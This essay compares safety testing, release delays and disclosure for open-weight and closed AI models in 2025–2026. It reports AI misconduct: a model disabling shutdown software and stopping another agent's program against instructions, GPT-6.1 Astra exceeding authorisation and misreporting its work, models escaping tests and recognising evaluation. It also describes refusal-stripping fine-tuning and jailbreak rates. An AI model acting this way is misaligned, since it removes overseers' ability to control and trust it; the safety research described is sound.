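In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that companies take such care without outside pressure because people will not use agents that do not do what they ask, and because developers face significant liability for harm. Both reasons apply mainly to products the companies host.

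### Between launching and withholding

A company that hosts its model can launch it with restrictions instead of withholding it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave selected customers access first. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. If something goes wrong, either company can narrow access again or withdraw the model.

The invented model from the earlier example had a 20% chance of a serious fault and was worth $200 million if released a quarter late. Releasing it at once was worth $130 million on average, and testing it for a quarter first was worth $160 million. Now suppose the developer spends that quarter selling to selected customers, who bring in $15 million. Their use would reveal any fault, which would cost only $25 million because so few people have access. This plan is worth 0.8 × (200 + 15) + 0.2 × (15 − 25) = $170 million on average, so the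 developer should launch to a few customers rather than wait.

A developer that plans to publish weights can do the same while it hosts the model, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3, but it loses that option once it publishes them. Sending the weights only to vetted customers helps little, since a single leak can make them public. With 50 customers and a 2% chance that each one leaks them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The developer can still publish a smaller or weaker model, or train the model to refuse more, but it cannot tighten either restriction after publication.

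Developers cannot always reverse the harm from closed models either. OpenAI could stop its agents in July but could not undo the break-in. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than over a published one. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to work on protection against theft, so the risk of permanently losing control of weights also affects its spending on models it never intends to publish.

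### Open and closed cases together

The table puts the main open cases beside the closed ones. The two Muse entries without a stated safety reason are there for contrast.

| Model or product | Form | Start and length | Stated reason | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI) | Open | February 2019, 264 days | Malicious use | Almost no revenue |
| Llama 2 34B (Meta) | Open | July 2023, never published in general form | Too little red-teaming | Little, since a stronger model came out that day |
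| gpt-oss, second delay (OpenAI) | Open | July 2025, 18 to 22 days | Safety tests | Little revenue, some reputation |
| Muse Spark weights (Meta) | Open | April 2026, first version never published | Safety | Adoption by outside programmers |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | August 2026, 66 days after the promise | None for the wait | Little |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Closed | April 2026, no end date announced | Hacking ability | Sales to the general public |
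| Muse Spark API (Meta) | Closed | April 2026, nearly two months by early June | Bugs and infrastructure | API sales |
| Muse agent (Meta) | Closed | April 2026, over four months | Security | Subscriptions |
| Riskier training environments (Anthropic) | Closed | August 2026, several weeks | Unauthorised actions in tests | Research time |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | August 2026, at most 27 days from the Critical finding | Hugging Face incident and hacking ability | Research time, some sales |
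| Astra's strongest hacking functions (OpenAI) | Closed | September 2026, no end date announced | Hacking ability | Sales for security work |
| Training of the strongest models (OpenAI) | Closed | September 2026, at most 11 days | A model reached the internet | Research time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | September 2026, cancelled | Exceeding authorisation, misreporting its work | The October launch |
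| Next frontier model (Anthropic) | Closed | November 2026, at least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards | Part of its lead |

### Irreversibility, capability or recent incidents

If developers delay open models because they cannot recall released weights, open releases should wait in cases where closed ones go ahead. The best example is Muse Spark in April 2026, when Meta launched the hosted model and withheld its weights on the same day. Differences in ability cannot explain why Meta treated the two releases differently, although planned API sales might. Altman and Clark both said gpt-oss was delayed because releasing weights is irreversible. But irreversibility does not explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could have withdrawn after a bad launch.

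If capability is the cause, we would expect the most capable models to be delayed whether they are open or closed. Mythos Preview and Astra fit this well. OpenAI paused Astra work on 7 August because of test results for a model that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. Capability doesn't explain the case of Llama 2 34B, since Meta published a stronger model the same day it held the 34B back. It also explains only part of the GPT-6.1 Astra case. The model's greater persistence contributed to the problem, but OpenAI named its conduct as the fault.

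Recent incidents explain much of the timing. Most of the closed cases date from August 2026 or later, after the Hugging Face attack. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the attack began a broader change in how AI companies thought about training larger models safely. OpenAI tied its two-week pause to the attack, and Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

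But Anthropic restricted Mythos, froze its training environments and moved its engineers in the spring, and Meta held back its agent in April, all before the attack. Incidents also do not always cause delays. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists under 5 August that a Muse model hacked another company during a security test. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 the same day and promised to publish its weights five days later.

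Capability and incidents are also hard to separate, because a model has to be quite capable to break out of a test environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down. The training pauses in particular are weak evidence about release form, because a model that escapes during training does the same damage whether its developer later sells access or publishes the weights.

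The clearest support for the irreversibility explanation therefore comes from a single pair of decisions about Muse Spark. A better test would be a company deciding whether to publish the weights of a model as capable as Astra, with no recent incident and no sales at stake.

### Why counting delays cannot settle the question

The table has nine closed entries and five open ones, but companies release closed models much more often. Between 2019 and August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two general-purpose language models, GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and delayed both for safety. That is a high rate for a company that launched many closed models in the same years, but if OpenAI had a 30% chance of delaying any given release, it would still delay both 9% of the time.

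The count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze became widely known only when it wrote about them on 31 August. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted more than three weeks earlier. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, about two weeks after OpenAI. Some of the rise in reported delays in August may have come from companies becoming more willing to disclose them. Closed developers, like open ones, can miss an unannounced date without outsiders noticing.

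Counting delays also misses the restrictions that closed developers use instead. If OpenAI had been about to publish Astra's weights, its worry about hacking would probably have led it to delay the release for a long time or cancel it. Because OpenAI sells access, it responded to the same worry by releasing Astra within four weeks with the strongest functions switched off for most customers. Judged by delays alone, OpenAI would look more cautious in the open-weight case, even if it had done the same amount of safety work in both.

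## The safety work done on open models and on flagships

OpenAI and Meta have both described the tests, training and filters behind open and closed models that they released within months of each other. Meta's report on Muse Spark runs to more than 150 pages, but some pages cover the model's personality. Comparing the kinds of safety work each model received, and whether that work would still protect anyone once the weights were public, is more useful than comparing the length of the reports.

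### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers used to judge the danger of an open model mostly by how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter before using. They therefore altered a model themselves, as an attacker would.

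Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still could not build a model as strong as gpt-oss from scratch. They do not say what their own test cost, and it also relied on software and data that OpenAI already had.

The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without weakening its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with the help of a web browser, and in hacking, through practice contests. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level.

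OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

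The hacking results were weaker. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training made little difference. In simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps, every model scored zero without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach.

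Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add little if any new biological capability, and they write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. But they may have understated what a skilled attacker could get from gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

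Besides SecureBio, the research organisation METR gave feedback on the test, but OpenAI made the decision alone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against its own framework without external oversight, and note that hundreds of copies with the refusals removed appeared after the release. Those copies are not evidence that OpenAI misjudged the risk, since it had assumed that people would make them.

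### What GPT-5 received

OpenAI launched its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss. It treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT Agent in July. Its launch announcement reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners that included British and American government institutes. The announcement also described always-on filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and procedures for acting against accounts that misused the model.

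The two models shared a good deal of safety work. OpenAI gave gpt-oss its latest safety training and screened the training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. So gpt-oss benefited from work OpenAI had already paid for on its commercial products.

GPT-5 almost certainly received more safety work in total than gpt-oss, because it was more capable and OpenAI had to protect it for as long as it was on sale. But gpt-oss received a demanding test that GPT-5 did not need in the same form, even though OpenAI expected gpt-oss to fall below its High capability threshold. When a release is final and safeguards are easy to remove, the economic model predicts heavy testing and little effort to harden the weights, which is close to what happened. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with only minor changes to their training settings.

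OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety faults in the smaller gpt-oss model, one of the few published sums for safety work on a single model. The contest opened when the weights came out, so its findings could improve only later models. If OpenAI had run the same contest on a hosted version a month earlier, it could have fixed the faults before releasing the weights.

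### Muse Spark before and after its safeguards

Meta's models are a closer comparison, because its open and closed releases of 2026 belong to one family. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the flagship would probably reach "high risk" in chemistry and biology if released without safeguards. It lowered that rating to "moderate or lower" with refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour.

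Meta's Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the time on BioTIER, a test of hazardous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran the refusal tests on the deployed system, and the weights alone might refuse less often.

Several outside groups tested Muse Spark. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that the model more often recognised that it was being tested than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. A separate human red team found a handful of ways to bypass the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch.

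The security company Irregular tested Muse Spark on two of its own sets of hacking tasks, as described in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, the university's researchers built a test of 5,874 scenarios in which a model under pressure can choose dangerous tools, and Muse Spark was less inclined to choose them than other leading models.

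Meta also measured how well Muse Spark handled the steps that usually stop real attackers, and compared it with three open-weight models that it did not name. Muse Spark beat the strongest of them on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3, but trailed it on biological threats, 50.0 to 56.3, and the two tied on carrying out an operation. On Meta's own tests, an open-weight model was roughly as capable as Muse Spark. A company that cared only about marginal risk could have used that result to justify publishing Muse Spark's weights in April. Meta kept them private, out of caution or for the commercial reasons it also had.

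In July Meta updated the model and began selling access to outside programmers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company could no longer rule out "high risk" in hacking either. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model's score without safeguards had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 in about three months.

Meta tested version 1.1 in up to three forms: the model alone, the model with all its safeguards, and a "Helpful" variant that had never been taught to refuse. The Helpful variant serves the same purpose as the first stage of OpenAI's test on gpt-oss. Part of a worst-case test is therefore now routine for a closed flagship, while training the model further towards harm remains specific to open-weight models.

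The update also made the model much harder to manipulate. In one test, the success rate of attempts to bypass its refusals fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. In another, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, the rate fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. In April, Meta had described most of its tests on agents as a baseline for future products, because users could not yet connect the assistant to outside tools in the ways those attacks needed, but by July they could. Meta did the work when a paying product needed it, as the argument from missing revenue would lead us to expect.

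### Muse Glimmer's inferred ratings

Muse Glimmer, the small model that Meta trained from Muse Spark and published in August, received less safety work. According to its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three danger areas. It tested Glimmer for chemistry and biology, but inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control because Muse Spark 1.0 was stronger and had received the same ratings.

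The scores below are percentages from Meta's documents on the three Muse models, and higher scores mean more ability. The table includes Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open-weight model, because Meta included it in the Glimmer comparison.

| Test | Muse Glimmer (open) | Muse Spark 1.0 (closed) | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
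| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 on all six tests, which supports Meta's general claim. Meta's choice of what to test also made sense. If a strong model is safe enough in some area, a weaker one probably is too. But Muse Spark 1.0 had reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, so Meta had to test Glimmer directly in those areas.

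For hacking, the inference is reasonable but incomplete. Meta based the flagship's rating mainly on its limited ability, but it also counted refusals and monitoring, and nobody monitors copies of Glimmer. The gpt-oss study is somewhat reassuring, since training that model specifically on hacking barely improved its performance. But Muse Spark's own Cybench score rose by more than 27 points between versions 1.0 and 1.1, and the Glimmer card doesn't state which version Meta trained the small model from. Meta also designed Glimmer to carry out long tasks on its own. A direct test would have settled the matter cheaply, because Meta already had one set up.

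The loss-of-control rating is harder to infer because it depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do, and a weaker model may behave worse. In a simulated workplace test, Muse Spark 1.0 acted against its users' interests at a rate of 47.7%, compared with 1.1% for version 1.1. Glimmer's lower ability doesn't show which of them it resembles. Testing Glimmer would probably not have changed its rating, since Meta had accepted the higher rate for Muse Spark 1.0, but people running Glimmer on their own files would have benefited from knowing the result.

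Meta trained Glimmer to respect limits on its tools, resist hidden instructions and protect private information. The model card does not describe any outside testing, or any attempt to test Glimmer by training it to be harmful. Meta's conclusion was probably right, because Glimmer is weaker than several models that were already free. Glimmer still got lighter treatment than the flagship, and the missing hacking test would have cost little.

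### Extra training for Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is the more serious case because Meta made it from a flagship, version 1.2. According to a PyTorch blog post cited in the Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, the additional safety training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when run without guardrails.

This training partly replaces the filters Meta would run on a hosted model, but it does little to stop anyone willing to retrain the model.

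Meta had earlier rated versions 1.0 and 1.1 "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for version 1.1 in hacking. Three kinds of protection brought the ratings down. The model's refusals remain when the weights are released, but detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users both require Meta to host the model. Meta nevertheless stated that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release.

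One possible explanation is that Kimi K3 had already given attackers most of the same help. Muse Spark 1.1 beat Kimi K3 on four of the six tests in the table, by about 2 to 6 points, and trailed on the other two. If version 1.2 was similar, publishing it would give attackers little additional help in chemistry and biology. The comparison is rough, because Meta may have tested the two models under different settings and none of these tests measures a real attack. Until Meta publishes its full evaluation report, nobody outside the company can check whether it reasoned this way or tried to train the refusals out.

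Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises the same standards for its frontier models whether they are open or closed. The post also says that Meta monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. Applying the same standards to both therefore leaves open models with less protection, unless Meta tests them more before release to make up for the lost monitoring.

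### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The safety work on Inkling, the open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, is an example of what a smaller company did for a model it published itself. The company has made openness central to its business and has no well-known closed flagship to compare Inkling with.

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests in three areas. It measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. It made direct requests for harmful content, including to models working with tools. It also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and sound.

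Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules.
- Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable people, including children and users at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

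This list is longer than what Meta's model card describes for Glimmer, although Thinking Machines is a much smaller company. But Thinking Machines had more reputation at stake, since openness is central to its business while Glimmer is a minor product for Meta. The models also differ in size and ability, so the comparison can't show that Thinking Machines is more careful in general.

Thinking Machines found its own results "in line with other open-weight models", but this is reassuring only if those models are safe, and some of their developers have published little safety testing. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, since small increases add up.

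### Filtering the training data

Most of the work described so far either measures a danger or trains a model to refuse. Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data suits open-weight models. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find it, understand it well enough to choose good examples, and train the model on it. Filtering helps closed models less because their developers can also block answers at the service layer.

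The best-known evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous biological text and kept their other abilities. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a flagship. Two of the researchers also led the review that later called filtering promising, so the review is not independent support.

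OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It screened hazardous documents out of the training data and also cut several collections of biological text roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full collections. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the text had no substantial effect.

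The results are compatible. A model can learn a fact from a few documents, so it may lose little if half of them are removed, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the dangerous ones. The researchers at OpenAI also saw an advantage in their result, since an attacker may gain little from restoring half the text if removing it made little difference. They left open the possibility that restoring the documents they had screened out would help an attacker more.

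Filtering has another limit, which matters more as models gain tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. In OpenAI's test, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. Someone who connects a filtered model to the internet can recover some of the removed information, at least where it is public. In July 2026 Thinking Machines still described removing specialised dangerous knowledge as an active research question.

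Filters also remove harmless documents, which could make a model worse at ordinary biology and lose business for a developer that sells to drug companies. A developer might accept that on a free model but not on its flagship.

A developer has to filter the training data before the long first stage of training. If it later decides to open a former flagship, it can't remove the knowledge in the same way without training the model again. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing used for training. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, filtering at the start would have cost under $1 million, while retraining on filtered data would cost another $100 million.

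This probably limited what Meta could do with Muse Spark Open. Meta said in its April post that it filters its training data, but it has not published how much it removed. By August, when it promised to open version 1.2, more safety training was the affordable option. Developers that keep opening their former flagships will face the same problem unless they filter each flagship's training data as if they were going to publish the model.

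### Counting the whole life of a model

Safety spending on an open model mostly ends at release, while spending on a flagship continues for as long as it is on sale. Meta, for example, published its first report on its flagship, Muse Spark, in April. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed in June for a variant of the same model, and the report on version 1.1 in July. Part of the June assessment was checking that the existing safeguards were still adequate, and they were. In July, Meta also had to design new protections for API customers.

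Open models also require some work after release. Meta found that early files for running Muse Glimmer contained a faulty template for formatting users' instructions. It corrected the files and used the model card to ask people who downloaded the old ones to download them again.

Filters are the easiest part of a flagship's running costs to estimate, because Anthropic has published how much computing its filters use. In 2025 it reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which check both requests and answers for dangerous content, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, and in January 2026 it reported that a new design added about 1%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Filters that added 1% to that would cost $27 million a year, and filters that added 23.7% would cost about $640 million. Anthropic does not run its strictest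 filters on every model, so neither figure is an estimate of what it spent on filters.

The following example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for one company's open-weight model and flagship over two years. The company spends $50 million a month on computing to serve the flagship's customers, and its filters add 1% to that.

| Invented example | Open-weight model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
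| Data filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Safety training | 3 | 3 |
| Standard tests for dangerous abilities | 2 | 2 |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | 3 | 0 |
| Outside review | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of delay | 1 | 1 |
| **Total before launch** | **12** | **8** |
| Filters on requests and answers | 0 | 12 |
| Monitoring, bans and fault reports | 1 | 24 |
| Testing of updates | 0 | 12 |
| **Total after launch** | **1** | **48** |
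| **Total over two years** | **13** | **56** |

Before launch, the company spends 50% more on the open model than on the flagship. Total spending on the flagship passes that on the open model early in the third month after launch, and after two years it is more than four times as high.

The larger total does not mean that the flagship is four times as safe. If the company used a filter that added 23.7% instead of 1%, its filters would cost $284 million over the two years instead of $12 million. Customers might be no better protected, but the company would appear to care far more about safety. Some of the monitoring would also serve other purposes, such as detecting the use of stolen credit cards.

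The open model's total is low partly because other people do some of the safety work. Meta's model card recommends that anyone who builds a product on Glimmer add guardrails and test the product for safety. If 1,000 businesses each spent $10,000 on this, the $10 million total would not appear in Meta's accounts. Companies that host open models could also run filters, though only for their own customers.

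The comparison also changes if a developer releases models often. A company that released four open versions in two years and repeated all the safety work each time would spend $48 million before launch, as much as the flagship in the example costs after launch. In practice it would reuse much of the work, as OpenAI did with its data filters and Meta did with its flagship's ratings. Reuse is sensible when the new model is similar or weaker. But it also makes each release look cheap, and a developer that relies on it must notice when a new version is capable enough to need fresh tests.

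## Independent comparisons across developers

DeepSeek and Z.AI, unlike OpenAI and Meta, release the weights of their strongest models and have no closed flagship. To find out whether DeepSeek and Z.AI do less safety work because their models are open, researchers have to compare them with other companies. Several outside groups have tried, some by testing the models and others by counting the test results that developers publish.

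### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or a weapon, and the model refused none of them. SaferAI used Z.AI's own API, so the result reflects any filters Z.AI was running as well as the model's training. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

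SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on such tasks. It presumably relied on other results for Opus 4.7's hacking ability, since its own test never finished. Refusals hide ability in this way whenever a tester records only a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model, avoids this problem on one biology test by reporting both how often the model refused and how often it was right when it answered.

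A few months' difference in ability is too small to explain the contrast between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7. But this doesn't show that Z.AI skipped safety training. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 in the weeks after its release. It found that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 therefore had some refusal training, which did not extend to SaferAI's tasks.

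Z.AI may have chosen not to make GLM-5.2 refuse cybersecurity requests. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang ask for much the same help with a software flaw. Anthropic can refuse the general public and lift the filters for partners it has checked, but a developer that publishes weights has to choose one setting for everyone. Hugging Face benefited in July, when closed models blocked its analysis of an attack on its servers and GLM-5.2 did not. Another possible explanation is that Z.AI spent little on preventing misuse. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the model.

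CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 would also have been fairer than comparing it with Opus 4.7, because a developer has more reason to make a stronger model refuse.

### Differences among open models

If open release were the main cause of weak safeguards, open models should all have similarly weak safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the results of tests on seven models by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI-governance software. In both columns, a higher percentage means a safer model.

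| Model | Weights | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Closed | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | over 99% | 97% |
| MiniMax M2 | Open | over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | Open | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B (Alibaba) | Open | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Open | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B (Alibaba) | Open | 87% | 32% |

Both closed models did well, and the open models ranged from 32% to 100% on jailbreaks. Two of the open models, both made by Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters, were 52 points apart. Openness, country, company and size can't explain that gap, but a newer training method or a decision to take refusals more seriously might. Seven models are too few to estimate the effect of openness, and two closed models from leading American companies are weak evidence about closed models in general. Far.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks,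 prompts that work for many kinds of harmful request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Refusal rates are also a poor guide to spending. Safety training on a few thousand well-chosen conversations can raise the rate cheaply. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss must have cost far more, but it did not change how often the released model refuses.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

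SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6% of 857 Chinese models. The firm's counting method may affect whether this figure is evidence of neglect.

SemiAnalysis covered releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that these included 741 product models and 116 research models. For each model, the researchers searched the model card, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. They did not count general statements that the company had trained the model to be safe.

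Researchers found published safety test results for 31 models, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, or 1.1% of those studied, had results by launch day. For open models, the launch-day figure matters more than the total, because later results cannot show what the developer knew when it published the weights. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

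The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a model. SemiAnalysis did not extend results from a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would score 12.5%, while a company that released a single model and published one thin result would score 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages. It also counted models from 2021 and 2022, many of them too weak to need a test for dangerous abilities.

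The firm did not count American releases in the same way, so there is no American figure to compare with its 3.6%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety documents for major launches, but each has also released small variants and updates that would lower its percentage in such a count.

SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available. Several of the nine companies release both open-weight and closed models, so the data could show whether a company publishes more results for one kind than the other. Press accounts give only the overall figure. Separate figures for each kind would be much better evidence of the effect of open release, because they would compare each company with itself.

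The firm said that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how the firm counted, because a single example would have disproved it. Releasing a model openly does not rule out such testing. Beam's developers assessed their model for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, compared it with twelve other open models, and rated its effect on risk as limited in all four areas.

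As Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the count measures public disclosure, not whether companies tested their models privately. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released evaluations of 15 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI models in July 2025, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Those anonymised results can't be counted because readers can't tell which models they belong to.

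### DeepSeek V3.2 and missing results

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, published its weights, and claimed that it was only slightly behind the best American models. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the model's documents mentioned no safety evaluations. He wrote that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any, but that it might have done them without publishing the results.

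The more consistently a developer publishes the tests it runs, the more strongly a missing result suggests that it didn't test the model. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a developer tested its model or didn't. If it publishes results for one in five of the models it tests, finding none lowers the chance that it tested this one only from 50% to 44%. If it publishes results for 19 in 20, the chance falls to about 5%.

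DeepSeek is probably closer to the first kind of company. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, gives it credit for 4 of the first 15 items, which all concern training data. DeepSeek did not disclose its main public data sources or the name of its web crawler, neither of which has much to do with safety. An unnamed source's account of unannounced evaluations, given to the South China Morning Post, also fits this pattern.

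DeepSeek has published safety results, including unflattering ones. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers list a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said a "risk control system" on its service dealt with the problem. Testers at the China Media Project still got accurate instructions for making explosives and poisons from DeepSeek-R1 on the company's website in about five minutes.

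DeepSeek might also have had a defensible reason to do little testing. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. CAISI later estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. On that estimate, V3.2 matched American models from about April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which the company had rated below High. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July. V3.2 was therefore probably below the level at which OpenAI would have required stronger safeguards, but only by about three months of progress. That is a small margin to rely on without testing, especially because CAISI's estimate covers general ability and a model can be unusually good at biology.

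### Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

By October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, was publicly testing DeepSeek's models. It ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, covering whether the model would go beyond its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The new model did better than earlier V4 systems in several evaluations, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

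In one test, Fangcun warned the model that software was about to shut it down. The model disabled the software in 39% of runs. When Fangcun also told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model mostly obeys a clear instruction, and without one it tends to put finishing the task first. But in a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

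DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, which makes the results more credible. But Fangcun probably had only nine days to test the model. Geo News (2026) reports that the tests ran through DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October, and the model came out on the 17th, so the earlier tests were probably on older versions. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use.

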